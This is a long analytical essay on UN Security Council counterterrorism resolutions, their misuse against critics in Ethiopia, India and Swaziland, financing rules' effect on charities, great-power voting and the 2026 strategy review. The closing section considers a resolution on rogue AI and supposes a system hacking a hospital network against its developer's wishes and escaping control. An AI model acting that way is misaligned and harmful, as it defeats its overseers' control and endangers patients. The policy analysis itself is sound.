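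UNODA also describes a forum that Japan and the Philippines held in Manila that month. Officials there repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge a system's effectiveness, and that practice mattered equally. Participants were especially worried about semiconductors, artificial intelligence and biotechnology, which cross borders in intangible as well as physical form. Resolution 1540 covers "technology", so a state's controls should apply to an emailed design as well as the machine built from it. But customs officers never see the email, so the government depends on the exporter to ask for a licence before sending it.

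## Human rights and the misuse of counterterrorism law

Critics of resolution 1373 hold it partly responsible for repression. The Security Council ordered every state to punish terrorism but let each government define the crime. Its Counter-Terrorism Committee then treated new laws as progress, and the Council did not penalize governments that used them against journalists or opposition parties.

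Critics differ on how far the resolution is to blame for human rights abuses. The Global Observatory described the violations as "direct and logical products" of the framework that the UN and others had built. Human Rights Watch's *In the Name of Security* (2012) argued more cautiously that the resolution "opened the door" to abusive laws, mainly because of what the Council left out. The stronger claim implies that there would have been noticeably less repression without the resolution, while the weaker one requires only that governments found it convenient.

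### Swaziland, Ethiopia and India

Swaziland, now called Eswatini, had banned political parties since 1973. Its Suppression of Terrorism Act of 2008 allowed the government to outlaw terrorist groups, and within months the government used it against the leading opposition party. The justice minister defended the act as "part of the UN conventions" that Swaziland had ratified. Human Rights Watch offers his statement as an example of officials citing resolution 1373, but the minister didn't name the resolution, and governments don't ratify Council resolutions. He may have meant the Financing Convention.

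The party had been illegal for decades, so the king's government had little need for the UN's help to suppress it, but the terrorism act added heavier punishments. In 2024 a court sentenced two members of parliament who had called for democratic reforms to 25 and 18 years in prison, partly under that act.

Ethiopia's Anti-Terrorism Proclamation of 2009 classed damage to property and disruption of public services as terrorism if the aim was to coerce the government for a political cause. The penalty ranged from 15 years in prison to death. Anyone who published a statement that readers were likely to understand as encouraging terrorism could be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The preamble mentioned agreements made under the UN and the African Union but not resolution 1373. Prime Minister Meles Zenawi defended the law by saying that its drafters had copied Western statutes word for word. The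 offence of encouragement resembles one that Britain created in 2006.

In January 2012 an Ethiopian court convicted three journalists and two opposition members under this law. According to Human Rights Watch, the evidence was mostly online articles critical of the government and telephone calls about peaceful protests. The authorities had denied all five access to a lawyer for three months.

Before Ethiopia had a terrorism law, it jailed opposition leaders and journalists under the ordinary criminal code, charging them with treason and other crimes after the disputed election of 2005. The journalist Eskinder Nega was jailed then, and again in 2011 under the terrorism law. The government evidently would have found some charge for him even without that law. But the law, passed in 2009, made it easier to jail critics because police could hold suspects for up to four months without charge and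 courts could accept intelligence reports that did not disclose their sources.

India is the critics' best example because its law cites the resolution by name. An earlier antiterrorism act had lapsed in 1995 after widespread complaints of abuse. In October 2001, less than a month after the Council's vote, the government replaced it by decree. The Supreme Court cited India's duties under resolution 1373 when it upheld the resulting act in 2003. Parliament repealed that act in 2004 but moved much of it into an older statute, the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, whose preamble has referred to the resolution since 2008.

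The 2008 amendments to India's Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act let police hold a suspect for up to 180 days without charge and require judges to refuse bail if the accusation appears true on its face. These rules can keep a person in prison for years without a conviction. From 2018 police used the act to arrest sixteen activists, lawyers and academics whom they accused of links to Maoist rebels. One of them, the Jesuit priest Stan Swamy, died in custody in 2021, aged 84, while awaiting trial.

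Even in India, the legislation had other causes. The Law Commission had recommended a new terrorism act in 2000, and Parliament passed the 2008 amendments three weeks after gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai. India would probably have legislated without the resolution. But the public had already seen one terrorism law abused and then allowed to lapse, and ministers could cite the resolution in reply to anyone who objected to another.

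Resolution 1373 bound Norway and Ethiopia equally. After a right-wing extremist murdered 77 people in 2011, Norway's government rejected calls to widen its definition of terrorism. Sweden's law lists 19 specific crimes that can count as terrorism. These differences come from domestic courts, parliaments and the press, so it is hard to argue that repression followed directly from the Council's orders. The weaker claim that the Council left room for repression still holds, because it did nothing to bring Ethiopian law closer to Swedish law.

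Many prosecutions combine terrorism charges with older offences, so the effect of the new laws is hard to isolate. In Bahrain, courts convicted leaders of the 2011 protests for taking part in demonstrations and criticising the government's human rights record, and sentenced eight of them to life in prison. Verdict's *Journalists, Protesters, and Other Terrorist Threats* (2012) notes that the punishments were based only "in part" on a 2006 terrorism law.

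### Counting laws and complaints

Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries with new or revised counterterrorism laws. The total includes countries that only outlawed terrorist financing, as the Council required, and those that amended their criminal codes. At least 51 countries already had counterterrorism laws before September 2001. The organisation examined 130 for its report and found eight common features that worried it, such as broad definitions, warrantless searches and special courts. It did not estimate how many governments had used these powers against peaceful critics.

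According to the report, some governments passed counterterrorism laws after a major attack on their own territory, and many others did so because of the Council's resolutions or pressure from countries such as the United States. In *Hijacking Counterterrorism*, the sociologist Stephen Smith Cody counted more than 260 laws in 142 countries, but he gathered the data with Human Rights Watch, so the two totals are not independent. He attributes the laws to both power politics and the spread of ideas between states.

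Human Rights Watch counted at least 47 countries that had passed laws on foreign fighters since 2013, the largest wave since the months after the September 11 attacks. The timing suggests that the Council's orders lead countries to pass laws, although the count starts the year before resolution 2178 required these.

The main source of evidence on how governments use their counterterrorism laws is a study by Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, an Irish law professor who was the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism until 2023. Special rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, a separate UN body from the Security Council. Her team held 13 consultations with civil society groups in different regions, ran two surveys and received 110 written submissions, 78 of them from civil society. It also analysed letters that UN experts had sent to governments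 about alleged violations.

Ní Aoláin (2023) reported to the General Assembly in *Impact of counter-terrorism measures on civil society and civic space* that about 62 per cent of the letters reviewed concerned judicial harassment, meaning the use of courts and prosecutors to intimidate people. Of the submissions, 35 per cent described alleged arbitrary detention, 27 per cent torture or ill-treatment, and 16 per cent killings outside the law. Respondents reported that authorities had arrested and prosecuted children as young as 13. She concludes that misuse is systematic and that the restrictions on civil society have a "direct link" to counterterrorism practice.

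These percentages are shares of the submissions and letters, not of countries or organisations, so they cannot show that 35 per cent of activists anywhere had been detained. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, and UN experts send letters because something has gone wrong. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how the same governments would have behaved without resolution 1373. It provides much stronger evidence of the range of methods and how far they have spread, because groups on different continents, with no obvious reason to coordinate their stories, described the same use of frozen accounts, travel bans and terrorism charges.

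Some judges have resisted the misuse of counterterrorism law. Ní Aoláin lists Honduras, India, Kenya, Niger and Tunisia as places where human rights defenders won release or acquittal. El Salvador's 2006 terrorism law defines "firearms" and "aircraft in flight" but not terrorism. Prosecutors there brought terrorism charges against protesters in 2007, reduced them to disorderly conduct, and then dropped the case.

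### What the committee asked about rights

The claim that the Council rewarded bad laws depends on how its Counter-Terrorism Committee reacted to them. Jeremy Greenstock, the committee's first chair, said in 2002 that monitoring human rights law was "outside the scope" of its mandate, but that the committee would stay aware of the subject.

In 2004 Human Rights Watch reviewed the reports that governments had sent to the Counter-Terrorism Committee. It wrote in *The CTC's Performance to Date* that it found no evidence that the committee regularly raised human rights on its own initiative. The committee mostly asked about formal steps, such as new statutes and departments. Human Rights Watch thought the committee might even be indirectly encouraging abuse by pressing governments for results without mentioning known violations. The researchers could not read the committee's letters to governments,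 so they inferred its questions largely from the replies.

The response to Egypt's Act 97 shows that two UN bodies could have different concerns about the same country. The act defined terrorism so broadly that it covered attempts to obstruct public authorities in their work. In November 2002 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, expressed alarm at the definition. A week earlier, the Counter-Terrorism Committee had sent its own request to Egypt. Human Rights Watch argued that a human rights expert on that committee's staff would have spotted the problem immediately.

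Egypt had been under emergency law since 1981 and passed Act 97 in 1992, so the Council caused neither. The Council failed in a smaller way, because it had Egypt's attention but apparently did not use it to address these laws.

One of the UN's replies to such criticism is that nothing in resolution 1373 requires abuse. That is true, and because the Council let states write their own definitions of terrorism, a government could obey both the resolution and its human rights treaties. But the Council mentioned human rights in the resolution only in connection with refugee status, and a government could point out that the UN Charter gives the Council's orders priority over other treaties. Navanethem Pillay, then the UN's human rights chief, told the Counter-Terrorism Committee in 2009 that "numerous" states had used the resolution to pass laws that departed from their human rights obligations.

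The Council next responded with resolution 1456, which foreign ministers adopted in January 2003. They declared that states must ensure that "any measure taken to combat terrorism" complies with international law, in particular human rights, refugee and humanitarian law. That June, Nigel Rodley, a member of the Human Rights Committee, urged the Counter-Terrorism Committee to read resolution 1373 together with resolution 1456. Otherwise, he warned, resolution 1373 could become "an instrument for circumventing states' human rights obligations", as Human Rights Watch recounts.

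The Council answered the argument about priority in Resolution 1456, because a government can hardly claim that the Council wanted it to ignore its treaties when the Council has declared the opposite. Defence lawyers can use this in countries with independent judges, but it helps little elsewhere because the declaration created no new reporting duty and no consequence for states that disregarded it. It also came sixteen months after Resolution 1373, so governments had already had time to pass their first laws.

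The third reply was to hire human rights staff. When the Council set up CTED in 2004, the plan included regular contact with the UN's human rights office, a step that Human Rights Watch (2004) welcomed. The committee appointed a human rights adviser to CTED in 2005, but the adviser was not allowed to advise the committee until 2006. The committee adopted a human rights policy that year, and CTED (2021) says that it and the committee now "routinely refer" to human rights in visits, assessments and recommendations for assistance. CTED (2023) also says that, in a survey of states' laws on incitement, it raised the issues of vague definitions of terrorism and the effect of financing rules on freedom of association.

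This is the most useful of the three replies, because an expert on a country visit can ask the justice ministry about a bad clause. It is also the hardest to check, since most visit reports are secret. In 2012 Human Rights Watch was still asking for enough staff to put a human rights officer on every visit. Civil society groups are best placed to tell the visitors how a government applies its law, but a decade later they told Ní Aoláin that the directorate often gave them no advance notice of its visits. They also said it did not explain how it assessed the effect of counterterrorism measures on civil society.

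### How financing rules reach charities

FATF's October 2001 recommendations on terrorist financing included one on charities, and until 2016 FATF described the whole sector as particularly vulnerable to abuse. Under its current Recommendation 8, governments should identify which charities are at real risk and apply measures in proportion to that risk.

Ní Aoláin reports that only six of the 118 jurisdictions evaluated by November 2021 fully complied with FATF's Recommendation 8. That figure overstates the failure a little, because "largely compliant" is also a passing grade. But most of the civil society groups that responded to her study said their country had never assessed the risk of terrorist financing in their sector. Some governments restrict foreign donations to all charities without assessing the risk, which most hurts groups working on unpopular causes because they struggle to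 raise money at home.

Banks also restrict charities' work, without any government ordering them to. A small charity that sends money to Somalia earns its bank very little in fees. The bank has to check the charity's partners and perhaps the shops where they buy supplies, and if it misses something, a regulator may fine it far more than the account will ever earn. The cheapest course is to close the account, a practice known as de-risking. FATF has criticised banks for this, saying that they should manage risk instead of avoiding it, but the banks still bear any fines.

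Participants in all of Ní Aoláin's regional consultations reported that banks had closed accounts, refused to open them, or delayed transfers for long periods, a practice known as de-risking. Banks rarely have to give their reasons, so a charity may never learn what it would need to change. To pay their staff, charities may then carry cash or use informal money dealers, which leaves investigators with fewer records than a bank transfer would.

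Aid groups also fear prosecution, especially where a listed group governs. A medical charity working there must deal with whoever controls the roads, and it may have to pay a toll or register with the group's officials. The Council's 2019 order that states criminalise funding terrorists "for any purpose" makes this fear reasonable, even though the Council also urged states to consider the effect on humanitarian work.

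American law bans giving listed foreign groups not only money but also other "material support", including training and expert advice. In 2010 the US Supreme Court held that this ban could apply to people who wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a Kurdish armed group, how to petition the UN peacefully. In 2018 the charity Norwegian People's Aid paid about $2 million to settle a civil claim that it had wrongly certified to the US government's aid agency that it had not supported such groups. The work at issue included a project in Gaza to teach young people about democracy.

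### The humanitarian exemption

On 9 December 2022 the Security Council adopted resolution 2664, which allows aid organisations to make payments and supply goods and services that would otherwise breach a UN asset freeze, provided these are necessary for humanitarian assistance or other activities that support basic human needs. Fourteen members voted in favour, and India abstained because it worried that militants would pose as charities. Ní Aoláin welcomed the resolution and credited civil society groups, which had spent years documenting the harm.

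The humanitarian exemption in resolution 2664 has no end date for most UN sanctions, but the Council at first applied it to the 1267 list for only two years. Resolution 2761 removed that limit in December 2024. The exemption mattered in north-west Syria, where Hayat Tahrir al-Sham governed while it was on the list. Before the exemption, an aid agency that paid the group a fee to get a convoy through risked breaching the asset freeze. The payment is now lawful if it is necessary for the delivery, although the agency should make reasonable efforts to limit the benefit to the group.

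The exemption leaves a good deal uncovered:

- It applies only to asset freezes that the Council itself imposes. A national designation under resolution 1373 stays in force, and so does the financing offence in national law.
- It protects the UN, the Red Cross movement, other international organisations, and government-funded charities that take part in UN aid plans, together with their partners. A small local charity outside that system gets nothing from it.
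- It covers basic human needs, so it probably does not cover a group that trains rebels in the laws of war.
- Banks may process the payments, but no one can make them do so.

Gaza illustrates the first gap. Hamas has never been on the 1267 list, so the Council's exemption does not apply to it, and aid agencies in Gaza must look for exemptions in the laws of each country where they bank or raise money. The United States added broad humanitarian exemptions to its sanctions in December 2022 but left its criminal ban on material support in place. The Council could close most of this gap by attaching the same exemption to its orders in resolutions 1373 and 2462. Without that change, aid agencies have a clearer right to operate among Al-Qaida's affiliates than among groups the Council has never listed.

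### Criticism after the 2026 strategy review

The 2026 review of the General Assembly's counterterrorism strategy left the text almost unchanged, although many governments had hoped to strengthen its human rights pillar. Ben Saul, the Australian lawyer who succeeded Ní Aoláin as Special Rapporteur, took part in the review and had asked for better protection in areas such as new technology, humanitarian exemptions and remedies for victims.

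On 8 June the United States circulated a much shorter text. Saul (2026), in *A House Divided*, agrees that the existing document is too long but objects to the American cuts. The US draft removed important references to privacy, surveillance, gender, human rights and the Special Rapporteur's post, while keeping or expanding provisions on biometrics, watch lists and passenger data. It won almost no support, and the existing text stayed unchanged. Saul considers this a significant but defensive achievement, because governments had begun to reopen commitments that had seemed settled.

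Writers at Just Security, some of whom work with a coalition of human rights groups, are less satisfied. They argue that the strategy has become "a ready cover" for governments that want to treat other problems as security matters. During the talks, several states proposed language equating hate speech with terrorism. Just Security's *The Cost of Consensus in the Eighth Review* had already said after the 2023 round that the search for agreement was blocking structural change.

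In the Asser Institute's *Interview UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul*, Saul says that the Security Council should stop adopting more repressive measures every year, because most countries do not suffer much from terrorism. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer 2026) describes his January 2026 report, which proposes a common definition of terrorism. A narrow definition would do more against the abuses in Ethiopia or Swaziland than another paragraph about respecting rights, but governments that benefit from the current vagueness have little reason to accept one.

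A more modest remedy, which would not need a new strategy, would be for UN agencies to check whether a government is likely to use their help against its critics before they train its police or help draft its laws. The UN already has due diligence rules for some of this work, but Ní Aoláin found that the Office of Counter-Terrorism did not comply with them, and according to Just Security, such checks are still not standard practice. While diplomats were negotiating the 2026 text, an official side event at the UN promoted one of the office's projects, funded by Russia and Egypt, on preventing "extremism", a term that many states had opposed because governments misuse it.

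## How the permanent members agree and disagree on terrorism

Nobody spoke at the meeting that adopted resolution 1373, so the official record contains no reasons for the five permanent members' votes. The usual explanation is that they shared the shock of the attacks, had no stake in Al-Qaida, could go on defining terrorism as they liked at home, and gave up very little. There is good evidence that all of this was true in September 2001. Scholars infer that it decided the votes, based on what the five governments said and did around that time.

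### Why none of them objected in 2001

Vladimir Putin telephoned the White House on the day of the attacks, before any other foreign leader, and China's president, Jiang Zemin, sent a message within hours. The next day NATO, to which Britain, France and the United States belong, invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time. But the Council had already expressed its sympathy in resolution 1368. Shock at the attacks helps explain why the five voted so quickly on a second text, resolution 1373, but it explains less well why they accepted one with no end date.

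None of the five permanent members was backing Al-Qaida or its Taliban hosts. The Taliban had recognised Chechnya's separatist government in January 2000, and that December Russia joined the United States in sponsoring tougher sanctions on the Taliban. China abstained on those sanctions, and its ally Pakistan was the Taliban's main supporter. On 19 September 2001, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, went on television to defend his decision to side with Washington. When the Council voted on Resolution 1373 nine days later, China could support it without abandoning an ally. China's later conduct over Pakistani militants suggests that this mattered to Beijing, though it never said so.

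China and Russia both linked the attacks to their own separatists before the vote. On 18 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that since the United States wanted China's help against terrorism, China had reason to ask for American support against terrorists and separatists. He was referring mainly to Xinjiang, a western region where China faced unrest among the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people. On 24 September Putin offered to share intelligence with the United States and to open Russian airspace to humanitarian flights. In the same broadcast he said that events in Chechnya, where his army was fighting its second war in seven years, were part of the fight against international terrorism.

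It is less clear that Russia and China voted for the resolution because it left terrorism undefined. They did not need the Council's permission to fight separatists at home, and in June 2001 they had already signed a convention against "terrorism, separatism and extremism" with four Central Asian states. They lacked other governments' agreement that these separatists were terrorists, and the resolution could not secure it because other governments were also free to define terrorism for themselves. In 2003 a London judge refused to extradite Akhmed Zakayev, a Chechen envoy whom Russia accused of terrorism, and Britain gave him asylum. China had more success for a while. The United States supported the UN listing of the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uighur group, in September 2002, but removed the group from one of its own terrorism lists in 2020.

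The five permanent members could easily meet the new duties. President Bush had signed an order freezing terrorists' assets on 23 September, five days before the vote, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 already covered terrorist financing. France added a financing offence to its law in November 2001 and China did so in December. The United States and Russia followed in the summer of 2002. All five had banks, police and courts able to apply such laws, and each had a seat on the committee that would monitor compliance. Governments seldom veto rules they already follow or are about to adopt, so ease of compliance seems the safest of the inferred motives.

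In the United Nations' *Security Council Press Statement on Twentieth Anniversary of 11 September Terrorist Attacks* (2021), the Council's members said they were "as united today as they were 20 years ago". By then, China had spent years blocking sanctions against a Pakistani militant, and the United States had vetoed a draft resolution on terrorism that the other fourteen members supported.

### China and Masood Azhar

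Masood Azhar founded the Pakistani militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed in 2000, soon after India released him from prison in exchange for the passengers of a hijacked airliner. The 1267 committee listed the group in October 2001 but not Azhar. India asked the committee to list him in 2009, after the Mumbai attacks, but China blocked that proposal and others in 2016 and 2017. Since a hold expires after some months, the "long hold" on Azhar was a series of holds and objections, each of which ended one proposal, so his accusers had to submit a new one.

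Chinese officials gave procedural reasons, saying that the committee needed more time or that its members had not reached a consensus. China was probably protecting Pakistan, though this is an inference. It had accepted that Jaish-e-Mohammed belonged on the list, so it is hard to see what further evidence it needed about the group's founder and leader.

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. Britain, France and the United States proposed Azhar's name again two weeks later, and on 13 March China placed another hold. The United States then circulated a draft resolution that would have put the question to the full Council, where China could have stopped it only with a public veto. China complained that this undermined the committee. On 1 May it lifted the hold, and the committee listed Azhar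 the same day.

The American threat probably helped, but other things had changed too. China said the sponsors had revised their case. The committee's published reasons do not mention Pulwama, and Pakistan, which was then on FATF's grey list, presented the omission as a success. Nobody outside the talks can say which of these mattered most. China continued the practice afterwards, holding up proposals in 2022 to list several other Pakistani militants, including Azhar's brother.

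China consistently voted for the sanctions regime and objected only when the committee applied it to people whom its ally did not want listed. Resolution 1373 names no one, which is one reason the five permanent members could agree on it more easily than on listing some individuals.

### The American veto of August 2020

By 2020 Kurdish-led forces in north-east Syria were holding about 2,000 foreign Islamic State fighters, as well as thousands of Syrian and Iraqi ones. Tens of thousands of women and children were living in camps nearby. Indonesia, which presided over the Council that August, drafted a resolution on prosecuting, rehabilitating and reintegrating terrorists, including foreign fighters. The United States vetoed it on 31 August, while the other fourteen members voted in favour.

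The American ambassador, Kelly Craft, called the draft worse than having no resolution at all, because it did not require governments to take back their own citizens. The United States had been bringing Americans home and prosecuting some of them. Britain and France were reluctant to take back adults. Britain had revoked the citizenship of some, and France preferred to have its fighters tried in the region. At least these two would have resisted the repatriation demand that the United States insisted on.

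All five permanent members agreed that Islamic State's fighters were terrorists and should face trial, but they disagreed over which countries should bear the cost and political risk. The veto did little damage because the Council had already asked states, in resolution 2396, to draw up plans for prosecuting and reintegrating returning fighters.

### The strategy vote of July 2026

Permanent members have no veto in the General Assembly, so one that opposes a text can only vote against it. The United States did so on 1 July 2026, when it forced the first vote on a review of the UN's counterterrorism strategy. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* records 140 votes in favour and three against, from Argentina, Israel and the United States. Japan abstained, but its delegate later said this was a technical error and he had meant to vote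 yes.

That leaves 49 of the 193 members without a recorded vote. The Indian news site Mangalorean also reports 49 absences, and treats the absent states as having avoided taking a position. Some may have done so, but small missions often miss votes, and a state that falls far enough behind on its dues can lose its vote. The other four permanent members neither opposed the text nor abstained.

The American delegate said that the strategy rightly set out the UN's role in countering terrorism, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. She objected to its length, which she put at more than 170 paragraphs, and to what it said about gender, diversity programmes and the UN's development goals. She also accused the Office of Counter-Terrorism of building an empire outside its mandate. The United States had offered a text of 14 paragraphs in March and one of 55 in June. She said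 that many states supported the longer text in principle, but Saul found almost no support for it. The Assembly never voted on the American text, so the vote on the strategy cannot settle how much support that text had.

Other governments also had complaints but voted for the strategy. Egypt and Iran regretted that the text left out proposals by Islamic countries, including condemnations of attacks on mosques and of the burning of the Qur'an. Ukraine accused Russia of a campaign of terror against civilians, and Russia replied that Ukraine was the one attacking civilians. The Assembly adopted the strategy despite these disputes because the strategy does not specify who is a terrorist.

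The American vote probably had more to do with Washington's view of the UN than with terrorism. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* reports that in December 2025, 41 of the 56 proposals on social and humanitarian matters had gone to a vote, and that the United States said it had opposed texts it considered divisive or irrelevant. In October 2026 the Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to three, with Argentina, Israel and the United States again the three opponents, according to allAfrica.

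### The September statement

On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks and ten weeks after the Assembly had voted on the strategy without reaching consensus, the Council's members agreed on a presidential statement about terrorism. The talks were reportedly tense, with disputes over references to specific groups and the language on new technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

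The Security Council adopted a presidential statement on terrorism in December 2022, when India held the presidency, as ThePrint's *Under India's presidency, UNSC adopts statement underscoring obligation of nations* reported at the time. It adopted another on 24 January 2025, proposed by Algeria in connection with a debate on terrorism in Africa. Global Issues and the Free Press Journal (2026) are therefore wrong to call the September statement the Council's first in five years. Because such consensus statements are less rare than this coverage suggested, the September statement is weaker evidence of renewed unity.

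Its contents were also easy to accept, since no member had to change a law or give up an ally to agree. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), the Council expressed concern about foreign fighters, drones and terrorists' use of the internet, and stressed that states needed to cooperate against the misuse of new technology. It was also concerned about a rising number of deaths, although the Institute for Economics & Peace had counted fewer deaths in 2025 than in any year since 2007. The drafters may have been thinking of particular regions.

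Al-Qaida is still the enemy the permanent members agree on most easily. At the same meeting the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told members that "together, we hunted down bin Laden". Pakistan, where American commandos found and killed bin Laden in 2011, attended as an elected member.

### Two failed drafts on Western Sahara

On 30 October 2026 the Council voted on two drafts about Western Sahara, neither of which concerned terrorism. One was vetoed by a permanent member, and the other fell short of the nine votes any resolution needs. Morocco controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front wants independence for it. A UN mission had monitored a ceasefire there since 1991 and was supposed to prepare a referendum, which never took place. The mission's mandate was due to end on 31 October.

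| Draft | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American renewal, October 2025 | 11 | 0 | 3 | Adopted |
| American draft, October 2026 | 11 | 1 (Russia) | 3 | Vetoed |
| Russian draft, October 2026 | 3 | 1 (United States) | 11 | Six votes short |

The American draft received two more votes than it needed, so it failed only because of Russia's veto. Waltz later told the General Assembly that the draft would have extended the mission's mandate for a year, and Western Sahara Resource Watch's *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO's future uncertain* gives the same length. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News states that the draft would have closed the mission in April 2027, but this seems to describe an earlier version. The draft would also have removed "Referendum" from the mission's name and made Morocco's plan for autonomy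 under Moroccan sovereignty the only basis for talks. Russia's delegate said this would impose a one-sided solution.

Russia then offered a plain one-year renewal. Only China and Somalia joined it in voting yes, while Britain and France were among the eleven that abstained, according to the Moroccan outlet Le 360's *Sahara*. The draft received three of the nine votes required, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026), so it would have failed even if the United States had voted for it. The American "no" therefore did not have the effect of a veto, although the campaign group Western Sahara Resource Watch describes it as a second one.

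The distinction matters politically because everyone can see which state cast a veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto. *Sahara marocain* (Le Site Info, 2026) reports that in November the American, British and French delegates used that debate to blame Russia for the loss of the mission. The eleven members whose abstentions let the Russian draft fail faced no such debate. Yes votes from six of them, with an American abstention, would have kept the mission going.

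A year earlier, the American draft had also won eleven votes, and it passed. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and United Nations (2025) records that Algeria did not take part. That draft treated Morocco's plan as a basis for negotiations. In 2026 the United States asked for more, Russia voted no instead of abstaining, and the mission ended after 35 years. Pan-African News Wire's *Western Sahara* (2026) reports that the mission had begun to wind down by 1 November.

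Deadlock ended this mission because its mandate had to be renewed every year. Another deadlock would not affect resolution 1373, since the Council's orders to states do not expire, but it could close CTED, whose mandate ends in January 2029.

### When the five have accepted general rules

The Council has given every state standing orders about its own laws in five main resolutions: 1373 in 2001, 1540 in 2004, 2178 in 2014, 2396 in 2017 and 2462 in 2019. All fifteen members voted for each of them. The five resolutions have several things in common:

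- They are aimed at private people and groups, and none of the permanent members was openly protecting the main targets when it voted.
- They leave the most dangerous words to national governments, or protect what the five already have. Resolution 1373 does not define terrorism, and resolution 1540 leaves the permanent members' nuclear arsenals alone.
- The five could carry out the orders with laws and agencies they mostly had, and the Council gave nobody the power to inspect or punish them.
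- A Western permanent member led the drafting each time: the United States for the first four and France for the fifth.

A new crisis seems less essential. The Council may need one to create a set of rules but not to extend them. The September 11 attacks, the exposure of the Khan network and Islamic State's seizure of Mosul came shortly before the first three resolutions, but nothing comparable prompted those of 2017 and 2019.

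The failures fit this pattern reasonably well. China resisted sanctions on a man its ally was protecting. The 2020 argument was over a duty that would have burdened Britain and France. In 2024, Russia vetoed a draft on nuclear weapons in orbit that was aimed at its own suspected programme.

These conclusions are inferred from very few cases, which are not independent because the last three resolutions build on the first. Diplomats also tend to drop a draft privately when they expect a veto, so the public record leaves out many of the failures that would test the pattern. It is also somewhat circular to judge that a duty placed little burden on a government partly because the government accepted it. The five agreed in cases that shared these features, but they might not agree whenever the features are present, and they might agree without them.

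Western states may not keep leading the drafting either. The United States led the drafting of four of the five resolutions. In 2026, according to a VOA editorial, an American ambassador told the Council's other members and the UN as a whole that her country would not support institutions that were "redundant, mismanaged, or misaligned with our priorities".

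## What a binding resolution against rogue AI would have to say

The Security Council's existing orders already apply to terrorists who use AI, because they concern people and not tools. If a member of Islamic State plans an attack with a chatbot's help, states must still prosecute him, deny him safe haven and freeze his money. The rules for the 1267 sanctions list expressly cover resources used for internet hosting, so a company that rents a server to a listed person is probably breaking them, whatever software he runs on it. A private group that uses AI to design a biological weapon falls under the laws that resolution 1540 requires states to pass.

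An AI company that unknowingly sells its services to a terrorist commits no crime under clause 1(b) of resolution 1373, which requires intention or knowledge. The Council has never ordered states to make developers test how their systems could help such a customer. It could close both gaps with a few paragraphs in its next counterterrorism resolution.

Rogue AI is a harder problem because it may cause harm that nobody intends. Resolution 1373 targets people who commit, finance or support terrorist acts. If an AI system breaks into a hospital's network against its developer's wishes, there may be no such person. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) notes that UN advisers have warned of systems "no longer meaningfully attributable to human, corporate, or state actors".

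### Published proposals

Several authors have proposed a role for the Council in AI, but their proposals concern military AI or the Council's own working methods. In November 2023 Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist, suggested a resolution on military AI in a paper for RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore. The five permanent members would first promise never to use AI in the command, control and communications of their nuclear weapons. The Council would then endorse these promises, as it had endorsed their earlier assurances to states without nuclear weapons, and call on all states to keep humans responsible for decisions to use force. Secretary-General António Guterres has also concentrated on military uses, urging the Council in December 2024 to help prevent a destabilising militarisation of AI (UN Geneva, 2024).

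Security Council Report recommends an informal expert group on technology and a running record of language Council members have already agreed on. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* suggests regular briefings on AI and a clearer account of when AI threatens the peace. According to the paper, the permanent members are too divided to create a new committee.

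*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose parties would support, or at least not obstruct, one another's "reasonable measures" to stop states outside the treaty from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. The clause is needed because a treaty, unlike a Council order, doesn't bind states that stay out of it.

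None of these proposals sets out Council orders about rogue AI. The clauses below are a thought experiment that adapts resolution 1373 to test how far its method can be extended, and no one named here has proposed them.

Anyone drafting such a resolution would have less to copy from than the Americans had in 2001, when the Financing Convention already existed. No treaty in force sets out what states must do about rogue AI. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI in March 2024, but according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), it is non-binding and asks states not to use AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights.

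### Finding a threat to the peace

The Council would first have to determine, under Article 39 of the Charter, that a threat to the peace exists. Security Council Report describes the Charter as neutral about technology, since its rules concern the effects of an act and not the means. It also describes the finding as political more than legal, which gives the Council a lot of freedom. The Council could word the finding in at least three ways:

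- A particular incident threatens the peace. This is the safest choice legally, but it would support only measures connected with that incident.
- Any rogue AI incident that causes serious harm across borders threatens the peace. The Council made a finding of this kind in 2001 about "any act of international terrorism", and it would support standing rules.
- The development of AI systems that could escape control threatens the peace. This would allow the earliest action, but the Council would be condemning businesses that are legal in the countries where they operate.

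The second is the closest to resolution 1373. Happold's objection that Chapter VII is for specific threats would apply to it in full. The Council would also have less evidence of a threat to cite than in 2001, when terrorists had just killed thousands of people.

The Security Council can evidently find a threat to international peace and security without anyone being responsible for it. On 18 September 2014 it unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, though no government or armed group had released the virus. Burci and Quirin (2014), in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations*, note that the Council had never before said this of a disease outbreak as such. The American delegate said that 130 countries had co-sponsored the resolution, more than any before it.

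The Security Council tied Ebola to peace by warning that the outbreak could lead to civil unrest and worsen security in the affected countries, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). A resolution on rogue AI would need a similar link, for example through threats to power grids, hospitals or military communications, because a company's loss of control over some software would hardly be enough.

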